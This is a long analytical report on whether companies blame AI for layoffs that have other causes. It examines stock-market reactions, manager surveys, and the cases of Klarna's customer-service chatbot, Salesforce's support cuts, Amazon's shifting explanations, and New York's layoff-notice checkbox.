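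The Financial Times did compare the companies with the market, but it used the Nasdaq, which is a poor match for them. Many were software companies whose shares had already fallen because investors feared that AI would take their customers. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks fall sharply as investors punish companies seen as losers* (2026) describes a day in February when the Nasdaq lost 2% and worries about AI competition hit software companies. In a year like that, a software company could trail the index by 10% without dismissing anyone. The fall in share prices may even have led some companies to announce AI-related cuts.

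This problem affects the next-day figure less. But only a little more than half of all shares rise on an ordinary day, so "fewer than half" could be slightly below normal or far below it.

Ma, whose study covers the longest period, attributes the weak reaction to hidden costs, mainly that layoffs make the remaining employees afraid of AI. In millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a site where staff rate their employers, comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and companies whose staff disliked AI were less productive. Investors may also have expected the cuts, or not believed that AI was the reason. Layoff announcements have usually lowered share prices, so an average return near zero might be fairly good.

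A better test would match each AI-attributed layoff with one of similar size at a similar company that gave a different explanation. AP's *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI* notes that AI is rarely the only reason companies give, so researchers would first have to decide which layoffs to count. Choosing the comparison companies is also hard. Researchers could group companies by sales growth, as an older Harvard Business Review analysis of the S&P 500 did. It found that companies with no layoffs still outperformed those that cut staff. Using direct competitors instead would remove the effect of the software sell-off. However, *Competitors' Stock Price Reaction to Mass Layoff Announcements* shows that rivals' shares tend to move with the announcing company's, because investors treat a layoff as news about the whole industry. Subtracting the rivals' returns would therefore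 also remove part of the reaction to the layoff.

### Why executives might try it anyway

Executives decide how to explain layoffs before they see how the share price reacts. According to Ma, managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to raise the company's value, and they can be wrong. A single share price jump like Block's may also make a stronger impression on them than a disappointing average.

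Companies may benefit from blaming AI even when their shares fall. In the example above, a company that bluffed lost 5% and would have lost 20% by telling the truth. The market's reaction can also be weak because too many companies use the same excuse. Ally Warson, a partner at a venture capital firm that focuses on AI, told CNBC that companies explain layoffs with whatever is in the media.

Chief executives also have an interest in keeping their jobs. In a Harris Poll from early 2025, which Lichtenberg mentions, 74% of chief executives thought they would lose their jobs within two years if they could not show success with AI. Dataiku, which published the poll, sells AI software and benefits from that belief. Still, if a board keeps an executive because the layoffs sounded like progress, studies of share prices will not detect that reward. Schloetzer told Quartz that AI makes an executive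 look like "a visionary instead of someone cleaning up their own mess".

Companies that are doing well have less need to attribute layoffs to AI. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 while reporting strong results. Its finance chief said the company wanted fewer layers of management and did not mention AI.

Carl-Benedikt Frey, the Oxford economist who thinks many of the cuts are meant to impress investors, told the Financial Times that he had not seen "any compelling evidence" that the companies were automating a lot of work. This is a reason to doubt that they are replacing workers with AI, but it is weaker evidence that they are trying to impress investors, because a company that cuts staff to pay for AI, or in the hope that AI will work later, would not have automated much either.

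Sam Altman's remark about AI washing has become stronger as people repeat it. In HRD's account, he did not know how common the practice was. Bose (2026), in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, cites a newsletter for the claim that Altman acknowledged technology executives do it "frequently". Altman is well placed to hear what other executives say privately. He also runs a company that many people blame for job losses, so he benefits if some of that blame turns out to be undeserved.

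### What managers say when asked

The closest thing to an admission comes from a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a site for jobseekers. People Managing People dates the survey to December 2025. According to NJBIA's *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs*, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints.

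The survey fits the Oxford Economics suspicion well, but its sample and wording make it an imperfect test. Hiring managers do not usually write the announcements that investors read, and "stakeholders" could mean staff, customers or a board. Managers can also emphasize AI's role without inventing it, so People Managing People's term for the practice, "strategic deception", would be fair only if AI had played little part in the decisions.

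Other answers in the same survey suggest that AI often played some part. According to *The Great Turnover* (2026), 9% of the managers said AI had fully replaced certain roles, and 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires. Another 45% reported little or no effect on staffing. If all 1,000 managers answered both questions, between 4% and 45% of them could have emphasized AI despite seeing little or no effect.

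Davenport and Srinivasan's survey for Harvard Business Review is better evidence, because executives reported what they had done and whether the AI was already in use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100 percent increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*, Harvard Business Review conducted the survey in December 2025 at companies around the world. Only 2% of the executives had made large layoffs because of AI already in use, while 29% had slowed hiring because of what they expected from AI.

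HRD's ratio of thirty to one probably comes from dividing the roughly 60% of the executives who had made anticipatory cuts by the 2%. But the 60% includes small and moderate cuts, while the 2% includes only large ones. Comparing only large cuts gives 21% against 2%, or about ten to one. Even that ratio suggests that executives who cite AI are more often betting on it than describing something it has done. Such a bet is not AI washing if they believe in it.

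*Is AI Coming For Your Team Next*, by the research firm Forrester, concludes that executives making AI-related cuts may not believe their own explanation. In Forrester's 2025 survey, 75% of business leaders agreed that AI was not a replacement for employees, yet 58% had slowed hiring until they knew more about its effects. But the survey describes business leaders in general, and those who made the cuts may mostly be among the 25% who did not agree. Forrester's analyst J.P. Gownder goes further in IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*, saying that in "nine out of 10" such cases the AI capability does not exist. That figure sounds more like an experienced analyst's impression than a count.

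### Reasons to keep quiet about AI

OODA Loop's *In recent layoffs, AI's role may be bigger* summarizes a 2025 report in which employment experts suggested the opposite, that companies were hiding AI's role in layoffs behind words such as "reorganization", "restructuring" and "optimization". Christine Inge, an instructor at Harvard, said that very few organizations would admit to replacing people with AI "even when that's effectively what's happening". IBM was an exception, as its chief executive had said that AI chatbots replaced 200 human resources employees.

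The experts, like Oxford Economics, were inferring a motive from outside the companies. Dismissed workers were closer to the decision but may not know the reason for it either. In a Resume Genius survey described by People Matters, 22% said their employer had confirmed that AI was involved in their job loss, and 31% suspected it without confirmation. Many of the 31% could be wrong, particularly after a year of headlines about AI layoffs.

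Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker found some evidence that talk of AI goes with real changes in staffing. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Walker's analysis of third-quarter earnings at nearly all S&P 500 companies. Those that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others. Companies that often discussed tariffs had also cut openings disproportionately, so AI may not have been the cause. If it was, the finding would fit Lisa Simon's view that AI mainly affects hiring.

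By August 2026 some chief executives were again playing down the link between AI and layoffs. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* reports that they faced the conflict Andy Challenger had described between pleasing investors and not alarming staff. In a CBS News and YouGov poll that month, 61% of US adults expected AI to reduce economic opportunities for most people.

Challenger counted few job cuts attributed to AI from August to October, which is consistent with employers becoming more cautious about blaming AI. But Procter & Gamble and Allstate cited AI in November, so any such caution was not universal.

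The denials were narrow. Microsoft said that the 4,800 roles it eliminated in July were "not being replaced by AI". Patreon, which helps artists collect payments from fans, said that its 20% reduction was not based on a belief that AI could replace humans. Etsy, the online marketplace, said that AI had not driven its 220 cuts but was changing the skills it needed, and a spokesperson told Axios that the company had chosen this framing deliberately. Microsoft's statement rules out replacement, and Patreon's seems to rule out cuts made in anticipation of it as well, but neither rules out cutting jobs to pay for AI.

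## Klarna and Salesforce: customer service work given to AI

Customer service is a good place to check whether AI has taken over departed employees' work, because companies already measure that work closely. The Oxford Economics briefing reportedly used Klarna as its example. Salesforce is one of the strongest candidates for real replacement, because its chief executive said outright that AI had let him cut support staff by almost half.

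If AI has replaced support staff, it must be resolving queries that people used to resolve. The number of conversations it handles doesn't show this, because a conversation can also end when the customer gives up. Better evidence would be fewer customers returning with the same problem and a lower cost per resolved query, including the cost of the AI. It also matters whether the company later had to hire people for the same work.

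### What Klarna's figure of 700 measured

Klarna's figure of 700 was an estimate of how much work a chatbot was doing, and the people who used to do that work were not Klarna employees. Klarna's statements therefore don't support the description of 700 job cuts that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attributes to the Oxford Economics briefing.

Klarna published results for its AI customer service assistant on February 27, 2024, a month after launching it. Klarna had built the assistant with OpenAI. According to OpenAI, which uses Klarna to advertise its business products, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". OpenAI also says customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

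Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company bought its customer service from outside suppliers. It had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. Fortune (2025) names the supplier as Teleperformance, a French call center company whose share price slumped after the announcement. Klarna's figures cannot show whether the agents it no longer needed lost their jobs or were reassigned to other Teleperformance clients.

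People probably mistook the number for a count of dismissed employees because Klarna had dismissed about that many people two years earlier. Silicon Canals' *Klarna unveils AI Assistant powered by OpenAI* mentioned the May 2022 layoff and put it at nearly 10% of 7,000 staff. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the layoff affected around 800 people, none of them customer service agents, and that the cause was a change in investor sentiment. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, so he is surely right that people had "conflated" two separate events.

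Outsiders can't easily check Klarna's estimate of 700. Splitting 2.3 million conversations a month among 700 agents gives each about 3,300, or one every three minutes of a working day. If every conversation had taken 11 minutes of an agent's full attention, the assistant would have been doing the work of about 2,600 people. Klarna must have assumed that agents handle several chats at once, that the 11 minutes include waiting, or that the assistant was getting the easy queries. The assistant took two-thirds of the chats but reduced the need for agents by only about a quarter, which suggests that easy queries explain at least part of the difference.

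Klarna also expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024. Siemiatkowski said this was the difference between what it had budgeted for suppliers that year and what it now expected to pay them. If the assistant kept up the pace of its first month, the saving would be about $1.45 per conversation, before subtracting the cost of running the AI.

Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, took these figures from the prospectus for Klarna's share listing and pointed out that the larger drop came before the chatbot existed. The two drops were almost the same in percentage terms, at 16% and 15%. The $37 million fall in 2024 is close to the forecast, but it could also continue a trend that had other causes.

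There are two reasons not to dismiss AI's contribution. Klarna's agents were already using an AI "co-pilot" before the chatbot launched, so AI may have produced some of the earlier saving too. The value of purchases made through Klarna also grew by 27% between 2022 and 2024, so the company would probably have spent more on customer service without some improvement in efficiency.

### Why Klarna's own staff shrank

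Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive, a trade news site. In its prospectus, the company attributed the decline to a strategic decision to cut headcount and to "leveraging AI in our business". Klarna said in February 2026 that the decline since 2022 had reached 49%, which implies about 2,800 employees.

Klarna's chatbot accounts for very little of the fall in the company's headcount, because the customer service agents whose work it took over worked for outside suppliers. The people who left Klarna were engineers, marketers and other office staff. Klarna often cites revenue per employee as evidence of what AI has done for it, but that figure leaves out the suppliers' agents and also rises whenever customers borrow more.

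Most of the reduction seems to have come from Klarna not replacing employees who left. It stopped recruiting in October 2023, and Siemiatkowski told CBS News a few months later that the company was shrinking "not by layoffs, but by natural attrition". The totals do not separate resignations from dismissals, but resignations could plausibly account for the net loss of 930 employees in 2024, or 21% of the staff, at a technology company that was hiring almost nobody. Klarna also sold its Checkout business in October 2024, and the 930 would include any employees who went with it.

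The 2023 figures fit the AI explanation less well. Klarna's staff fell by 1,175 that year, over 40% of the total decline since 2022, and the hiring stop covered only the last three months of the year. Even by the end of 2024, only about 200 of roughly 3,500 employees were using AI for their core tasks, according to heise online's *Payment service provider Klarna has not been hiring for a year*. It seems more likely that Klarna had found it could manage with fewer people, though those 200 might have been automating everyone else's work.

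Over-hiring may explain why Klarna's workforce shrank. The company had grown to about 7,000 people by the spring of 2022, when investors turned against companies like it, and it has been getting smaller ever since. Weak demand cannot be the reason, since Klarna's revenue doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Oxford Economics had this kind of case in mind when it wrote about companies dressing up layoffs, except that Klarna mostly avoided layoffs. An employer that stops hiring adds nothing to a count of announced job cuts, whether or not AI is the reason.

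Klarna had a strong incentive to attribute its smaller workforce to AI because it was preparing to go public. Fintech Takes found that cutting costs with AI was a big part of the company's pitch to investors. In Fortune (2024), Siemiatkowski set an eventual target of 2,000 employees. The headcount figures in the prospectus are reliable because a company can get into serious legal trouble for misstating them, but Klarna's explanation for them is much harder to disprove.

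Klarna went public in September 2025 at $40 a share. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the company sold 5 million new shares and existing shareholders sold more than 29 million, so most of the immediate benefit from a high price went to those shareholders. Siemiatkowski owned about 7% of the company and sold none of it, which makes it less likely that he was talking up AI for a quick profit, although he still had a strong reason to want the listing to succeed. By May 2026 the shares had fallen to $13.69, according to City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter*.

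### Klarna's return to human agents

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Outsource Accelerator quotes him admitting that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". This is presumably the partial reversal that the briefing reportedly mentioned.

The recruits were mainly meant to replace other human agents, not to take work back from the chatbot. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which remote workers would log in when they wanted to, in "an Uber-type of setup". Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna was still getting from suppliers, and he planned for the chatbot to keep the queries it already had.

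Business Insider's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support* reported that Klarna had also put employees whose roles were no longer a priority into an internal pool, and that some of them had moved to customer support. Employees could lose their jobs if Klarna found no suitable role for them, so by then the company was no longer relying only on people choosing to leave.

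The day before Klarna's shares began trading, Siemiatkowski said in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) that the company had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting course. It had just over two dozen open positions, very few for a company of its size. He added that small savings would not impress investors, who would look for growth. The admission that service had suffered probably suited the listing as well as the earlier boasts had, because it came with a promise to fix the problem.

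Meanwhile, the chatbot's workload kept growing. CXM (2025) reported that it was doing the work of 853 agents by November 2025 and had saved about $60 million. Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?* gave the company's figure as 1,000 agents in August 2026, though the article also used an out-of-date headcount. The increase from 700 agents to 1,000 is 43%, but purchases through Klarna also grew, by about 20% in 2025 and by 18% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, so the AI's workload may only have kept pace with the business.

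The costs also suggest this. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) reports adjusted spending on customer service and operations of $57 million for the quarter, up from $48 million a year earlier. The 18% increase matched the growth in purchases and amounted to about 10% more per active customer. Exchange rates account for some of it, but the savings of 2023 and 2024 had clearly stopped, as one would expect if Klarna was paying for better service and the chatbot had already taken most of the easy queries.

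By mid-2026 Klarna had settled on using its chatbot for simple requests and outside gig workers for harder ones, according to AInauten's *Gig workers are endlessly exploited*, which summarizes a Guardian article. The company was still growing, though more slowly. Klarna (2026) reported in November that it had 122 million active customers, 7% more than a year before, and that its quarterly revenue had risen by 12%.

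Klarna is therefore a better example of replacement than the briefing's reported description suggests. AI took over a substantial part of its customer service work in 2024 and was still doing it more than two years later. The briefing's point that replacement is harder than it looks still holds for the remaining queries, where Klarna cut costs too far and customers noticed. But the agents Klarna no longer needed worked for a contractor, and Klarna announced no layoff when the chatbot took over, so the Challenger count would not have included them.

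### Salesforce and its 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce sells companies software for managing their dealings with customers. In late summer 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that he credited Agentforce, the company's system of AI agents. Agentforce and human staff had each held about 1.5 million conversations with customers over the same period, and their satisfaction scores were "about the same".

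Unless Salesforce's remaining support staff had slowed down, some of the AI's conversations must have been ones that staff would not otherwise have had, perhaps with customers who would once have searched the help pages. AI and people each handled half of the 3 million conversations, while support staff fell 44%, from 9,000 to 5,000. If Salesforce had only 5,000 support staff for the whole period, the original 9,000 would have handled 2.7 million conversations at the same pace. If the staff shrank gradually, the figure would be lower still.

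The human conversations were also unusually long. If the period was January to August, each of those 5,000 people handled fewer than two a day, whereas Klarna's estimate implies about 150 a day for a full-time agent. Salesforce's customers are businesses, and the company calls some of its support staff engineers. Counting conversations gives an AI agent's answer to a simple password question the same weight as an engineer's day of work on a broken database.

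In TechRepublic's *Salesforce 'Needs Less Heads,' So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*, a Salesforce spokesperson described the change more cautiously than Benioff had, saying that the number of support cases had declined and that the company no longer needed to "actively backfill" support engineer roles, meaning it did not replace people who left. But losing 44% of a workforce in about eight months would be extraordinarily fast through ordinary departures alone. Klarna lost 21% in a full year. Either Salesforce also dismissed people or moved them to other jobs, or the 9,000 figure is older than it sounds.

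Benioff said he had been able to "rebalance" his headcount, which suggests that some people moved to other roles at the company. Salesforce Ben, a site for people who work with the company's software, counted 653 open positions in sales, 186 in customer success and 106 in software engineering in April 2025. Together these would have taken fewer than a quarter of the 4,000, although more positions will have opened later and outsiders will have filled some of them. The 4,000 is the fall in the number of support jobs, and the number of people who lost their employment may be much smaller.

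TechRepublic also reported that support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of 2025. Timing could explain most of the gap between that figure and the 44% cut in staff. If the staff shrank at a steady rate, the average headcount over the period was only 22% lower than at the start. The cost of the AI, or higher pay for the remaining engineers, could account for the rest. If the 17% instead compares the latest monthly costs with January's, something else offset more than half of the expected saving.

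Salesforce has a more direct interest in this story than Klarna had, because it sells the AI agents it was praising. Benioff called the company "customer zero" for Agentforce, and every support job Salesforce says it no longer needs helps it sell the product. The figures may still be true, and Salesforce may well be better than most companies at using its own software. But a chief executive who is selling a product will choose the most impressive true numbers, which here are counts of conversations rather than costs.

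*Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps*, from a venture capital firm's newsletter called FastForward, suggested that new pressure from activist investors, who buy a company's shares and push its managers to raise profits, may also have contributed to the cuts. This is compatible with Benioff's account. AI can save support staff time without forcing a company to cut jobs, since the company could use that time to answer customers faster, and investors may have influenced Salesforce's choice.

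In the same interview, Benioff described AI doing sales work that nobody had been doing. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*, Salesforce had built up 100 million sales leads over 26 years that it never had enough people to call, and AI was now processing about 10,000 leads a week.

Only weeks earlier, Benioff had told a conference that AI would not wipe out white-collar jobs and had promised "radical augmentation", as Morgan (2025) points out in *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division*. Both statements could be true if most of the support staff found other work at the company. When the interview caused an outcry, he retracted nothing, saying that it was hard for everybody "to get their head around what's possible", according to Mitchell (2025) in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*.

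### Why equal satisfaction scores can mislead

Both companies said that customers were about as satisfied with AI as with people, but Siemiatkowski later admitted that Klarna's service had got worse. Both statements can be true because AI and people get different queries.

Suppose two-thirds of queries are easy and one-third are hard, and human agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy queries and 70% of those with hard ones. Overall, they satisfy 83%. The company then gives all the easy queries to an AI that satisfies only 70% of those customers, while human agents keep the hard queries and still satisfy 70%. The company can now truthfully say that its AI satisfies customers as often as its human agents do, even though overall satisfaction has dropped from 83% to 70%.

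A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning similar queries to AI or to people and comparing the results. It could also publish its overall satisfaction score from before and after the change. Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is more informative than the satisfaction scores, because it is a change over time. It covers only the assistant's first month, though, and some customers may have stopped asking because they had given up.

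The table summarizes the evidence of replacement. "Not given" means that the statements and news reports discussed above omit the figure.

| Evidence | Klarna | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that AI handled | Two-thirds of chats in early 2024 | About half in 2025 |
| Repeat contacts | Down 25% in the first month | Not given |
| Customer satisfaction | Equal to human agents in 2024; "lower quality" admitted in 2025 | About equal to human agents |
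| Total support costs | Down 15% in 2024; rising with purchases by 2026 | Down 17% in 2025 |
| Cost per resolved query | Not given | Not given |
| New human agents | Yes, on flexible terms, from 2025 | Not given |

Klarna's evidence is stronger than Salesforce's, mainly because its stock market listing forced it to publish several years of costs. In both cases, AI very probably took over some work people had been doing. The evidence does not show that AI took over all the work of the 700 agents or the 4,000 support staff.

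### Companies that hire people back

Klarna now appears regularly in stories about companies that regret replacing people with AI. IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (2026) described employers reversing these layoffs because they had not produced the expected savings. Four months later, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) named Klarna and the carmaker Ford. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which also reversed a cut in customer service jobs, is another common example.

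These stories show that some employers cut too far, but not how common reversals are. Measuring that would require following every company that made such cuts, including those that did fine afterwards and had no reason to tell a reporter. Klarna's return to human agents may not count as a full reversal, since its chatbot was doing more work afterwards than before.

Rehiring could also be more common than the stories suggest. A company that has cut too many support staff can ask a supplier for more agents or pay gig workers by the hour instead of hiring employees. Its headcount then stays as low as it was when the company announced the savings.

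## Amazon: one round of cuts, several explanations

Klarna and Salesforce both said that AI had taken over customer service work. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted that AI would shrink the company's office workforce, but when Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs four months later, he said AI was not really the reason. Some news stories about the Oxford Economics briefing still used Amazon as an example. The company has explained its layoffs in several ways since 2023, and the order of those explanations matters because reporters often combined statements made months apart.

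### What Amazon said, and when

Amazon first blamed its layoffs on rapid hiring. It dismissed 27,000 people in late 2022 and 2023, according to a Verge article reproduced in techyes' *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*. When Jassy announced 9,000 of those cuts, he told staff that most of the company's businesses had "added a significant amount of headcount" over several years.

On June 17, 2025, Jassy sent employees a message about AI. He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of jobs, and that the net effect was hard to know. He nevertheless expected AI to reduce the total corporate workforce "in the next few years". He announced no layoffs and gave no number. He also wrote that Amazon was still near the beginning of its use of AI.

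Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, announced the 14,000 cuts in a memo that Amazon published on October 28. Her main reasons were to remove layers of management, reduce bureaucracy and shift resources to the company's "biggest bets". She brought up AI only to explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She wrote that AI was helping companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly". Her argument was about keeping up with competitors, and she did not claim that AI was doing the work of anyone who was leaving.

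That day an Amazon spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, told The Verge that AI was not behind the "vast majority" of the cuts, which does not rule out that it was behind some. Two days later, on a quarterly earnings call, Jassy said the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and was about culture. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, took this to mean that the employees were a poor cultural fit. But in the longer quotation in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025), Jassy talked about the company's structure, saying that a business that grows quickly for several years ends up with "a lot more people" and "a lot more layers".

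Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 more job cuts on January 28. Galetti did not mention AI. She presented the cuts as the rest of the same reorganization, which some teams had not finished in October, and said Amazon did not plan to announce broad reductions every few months.

The cuts since then seem to have been smaller. In July Amazon eliminated an undisclosed number of roles in the division that builds its large AI models. A spokesperson said the company was "sharpening our focus" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). In October it cut fewer than 1,000 office jobs, mainly in its stores division (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*). It cut hundreds more on December 1, and a spokesperson said only that the new structure would help the company "deliver on our priorities" (KIRO 7, 2026, *Amazon lays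 off hundreds of corporate employees*).

| Date | Amazon's explanation | Kind of cut it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Years of adding staff | Another main cause: over-hiring |
| June 2025 | AI will shrink the corporate workforce | Anticipatory, if later cuts followed from it |
| October 28, 2025 | Fewer layers, and resources for the "biggest bets" | Another main cause, possibly with budget reallocation |
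| October 30, 2025 | Culture, and layers left by fast growth | Another main cause: over-hiring |
| January 2026 | Teams completing the October changes | Another main cause |
| July 2026 | Sharper focus in the AI division | Another main cause: changed priorities |
| December 2026 | A better team structure | Too vague to classify |

None of these explanations is that AI replaced workers. Jassy said that rapid growth had left Amazon with extra people and layers, which is a polite way of describing over-hiring. Oxford Economics suspected companies of avoiding that explanation, among others.

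### How well the explanations fit the figures

Amazon's sales and profit were growing, so weak demand was not the reason for the cuts. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* reports sales of $180 billion for the third quarter of 2025, up 12% from a year earlier, and operating income of $17.4 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that profit rose nearly 40%, to about $21 billion. The German broadcaster DW said Amazon was adapting to slightly lower demand than during the lockdowns, which may be true of some of its businesses but cannot be true of the whole company.

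The evidence for over-hiring is better, though the figure reporters usually cite, that Amazon's workforce doubled during the pandemic, is weak evidence for it. Only about 350,000 of Amazon's 1.56 million employees in October 2025 had corporate jobs, according to *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market* (Chapman, 2025). Most of the others worked in warehouses and delivery, so the total could have doubled without much growth in the offices. Jassy's 2023 message is more useful because the 9,000 cuts he was explaining fell mostly on cloud computing, human resources, advertising and the streaming site Twitch, which mainly employ office staff.

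The timing is harder to explain. Amazon had already dismissed 27,000 people by the end of 2023, so it must either have left many of the extra layers in place or added new ones. Jassy explained where the layers came from but not why he decided to remove them in the autumn of 2025. Something else, such as the cost of AI or an expectation that Amazon would soon need fewer people, could have made him less willing to tolerate them.

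Amazon's spending on AI is the most obvious possible explanation for the cuts. OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026) reported that experts thought Amazon and other technology companies were cutting staff to free up capital for data centers. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year. Peter Cappelli's estimate for Meta implies savings of $200,000 a year per job. At that rate, cutting 30,000 jobs would save Amazon $6 billion a year, less than 3% of its planned capital spending.

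That comparison makes the saving look less important than it is, because a company spreads the cost of its equipment over the years it expects to use it. If Amazon spread the $220 billion over six years, its annual profit would fall by about $37 billion, and the saving from the layoffs would offset about a sixth of that. An executive worried about profits could well think the layoffs worthwhile. Jassy said the October cuts were "not really financially driven", but that is hard to reconcile with Galetti's statement that they would help shift resources to the company's biggest bets.

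Galetti wrote in both memos that Amazon would keep hiring in "strategic" areas, but she did not name any. In July, Amazon cut jobs even in the division that builds its AI models.

There is also some evidence for anticipatory cuts. OPB reported that some Amazon employees were increasingly expected to use AI tools to make up for lost colleagues. Employees would experience this after an anticipatory cut, but short-staffed managers might ask the same of them after any layoff.

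The October cuts affected logistics, payments, video games and cloud computing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025). Cuts across such different businesses fit the removal of management layers better than the automation of one kind of work. AI could still have contributed, since programmers and analysts work in all of those units.

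The combined figure of 30,000 equals almost 9% of Amazon's corporate staff, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, called it the largest workforce reduction in the company's history. But the number of employees who actually left could be higher or lower. Galetti described the 14,000 as an "overall reduction" after hiring in some areas, whereas the 16,000 was the number of roles affected. Amazon also gave most of the affected employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company.

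### Who connected the layoffs to AI

Both Amazon and the press linked job cuts to AI. Jassy had predicted that AI would reduce the workforce, and Galetti mentioned AI in the memo that announced a reduction. Bloomberg began its story by saying that the cuts came just months after Jassy's warning, and Axios made a similar connection in its headline, *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes* (2025). The Verge went further and initially reported that Amazon had blamed AI.

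It was reasonable to mention the June message, but readers were likely to conclude that Amazon cut 14,000 jobs because AI could do the work, and neither document contains that claim. WYSU's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) was more careful. Its headline described Amazon as cutting jobs "as it spends big on AI", which is accurate whether or not one caused the other.

Jassy's denial fits poorly with the Oxford Economics suspicion because he made it on a call with investors. He could have repeated the AI explanation he wrote in June, but he cited over-hiring instead. He may have wanted to reassure staff or avoid a political argument about AI and jobs. He may also have been telling the truth. By adding "not right now at least", he left himself room to cite AI later.

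Challenger may still have counted Amazon's cuts as AI-attributed, but its monthly totals do not show which reason it assigned to them. If it put all 14,000 under AI, Amazon accounted for 45% of the AI-attributed cuts in October 2025 and about a quarter of those that Oxford Economics relied on. The briefing's case that employers rarely blame AI would then be stronger than Oxford Economics realized, because one of the largest employers in the count had denied that AI was the reason for its cuts.

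### New York's checkbox

Public statements about layoffs are partly publicity, so comparing them with what companies tell the government is useful. New York made this possible in March 2025 by adding a checkbox to its mass-layoff notices for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. According to National Law Review, the state asks any employer that ticks the box to name the technology. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that the state's notice law applies to private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in New York. ("WARN" stands for Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification, the name of the federal law and of several state versions.)

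Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers over almost a year, affecting nearly 28,300 employees. None of the employers ticked the box for AI. Any notice Amazon filed in that period therefore also left AI out, which is consistent with what Jassy told investors. The comparison would be more revealing for a company that had told investors AI was a reason for its layoffs.

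The absence of ticks is more surprising if AI-driven layoffs are common among employers. If one employer in twenty had a reason to tick the box and all of them were honest, the chance that none of 162 would tick it is about 1 in 4,000. If the rate was one in a hundred, the chance is about one in five. Challenger's 4.5% for 2025 is a share of job cuts, not of employers, so a few large announcements could produce it. The unticked boxes are therefore compatible with AI having caused some large layoffs elsewhere.

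Employers could also have had honest reasons to leave the box blank. National Law Review points out that the state had not defined the terms, and that employers could not easily tell whether answering was mandatory or whether AI had to be the only cause. The answer also depends on the kind of layoff:

- An employer that has replaced people with AI should tick the box.
- One making an anticipatory cut could reasonably leave it blank, because the automation has not happened yet.
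- One cutting wages to pay for AI could leave it blank too, because buying AI is different from automating the jobs that it cut.
- One whose sales have fallen should leave it blank, even if it has told investors a story about AI.

On this reading, a company clearly needs to tick the box only if AI replaces workers. It could blame AI in a press release, leave the box blank and be truthful both times. The form also doesn't cover hiring freezes or cuts in outsourced work like Klarna's. The person who fills it in may not know why senior managers chose to cut those jobs.

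Companies may also have less innocent reasons for not ticking the box. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that employers might be reluctant to admit AI's role. Ticking the box has no obvious benefit for a company and may attract reporters.

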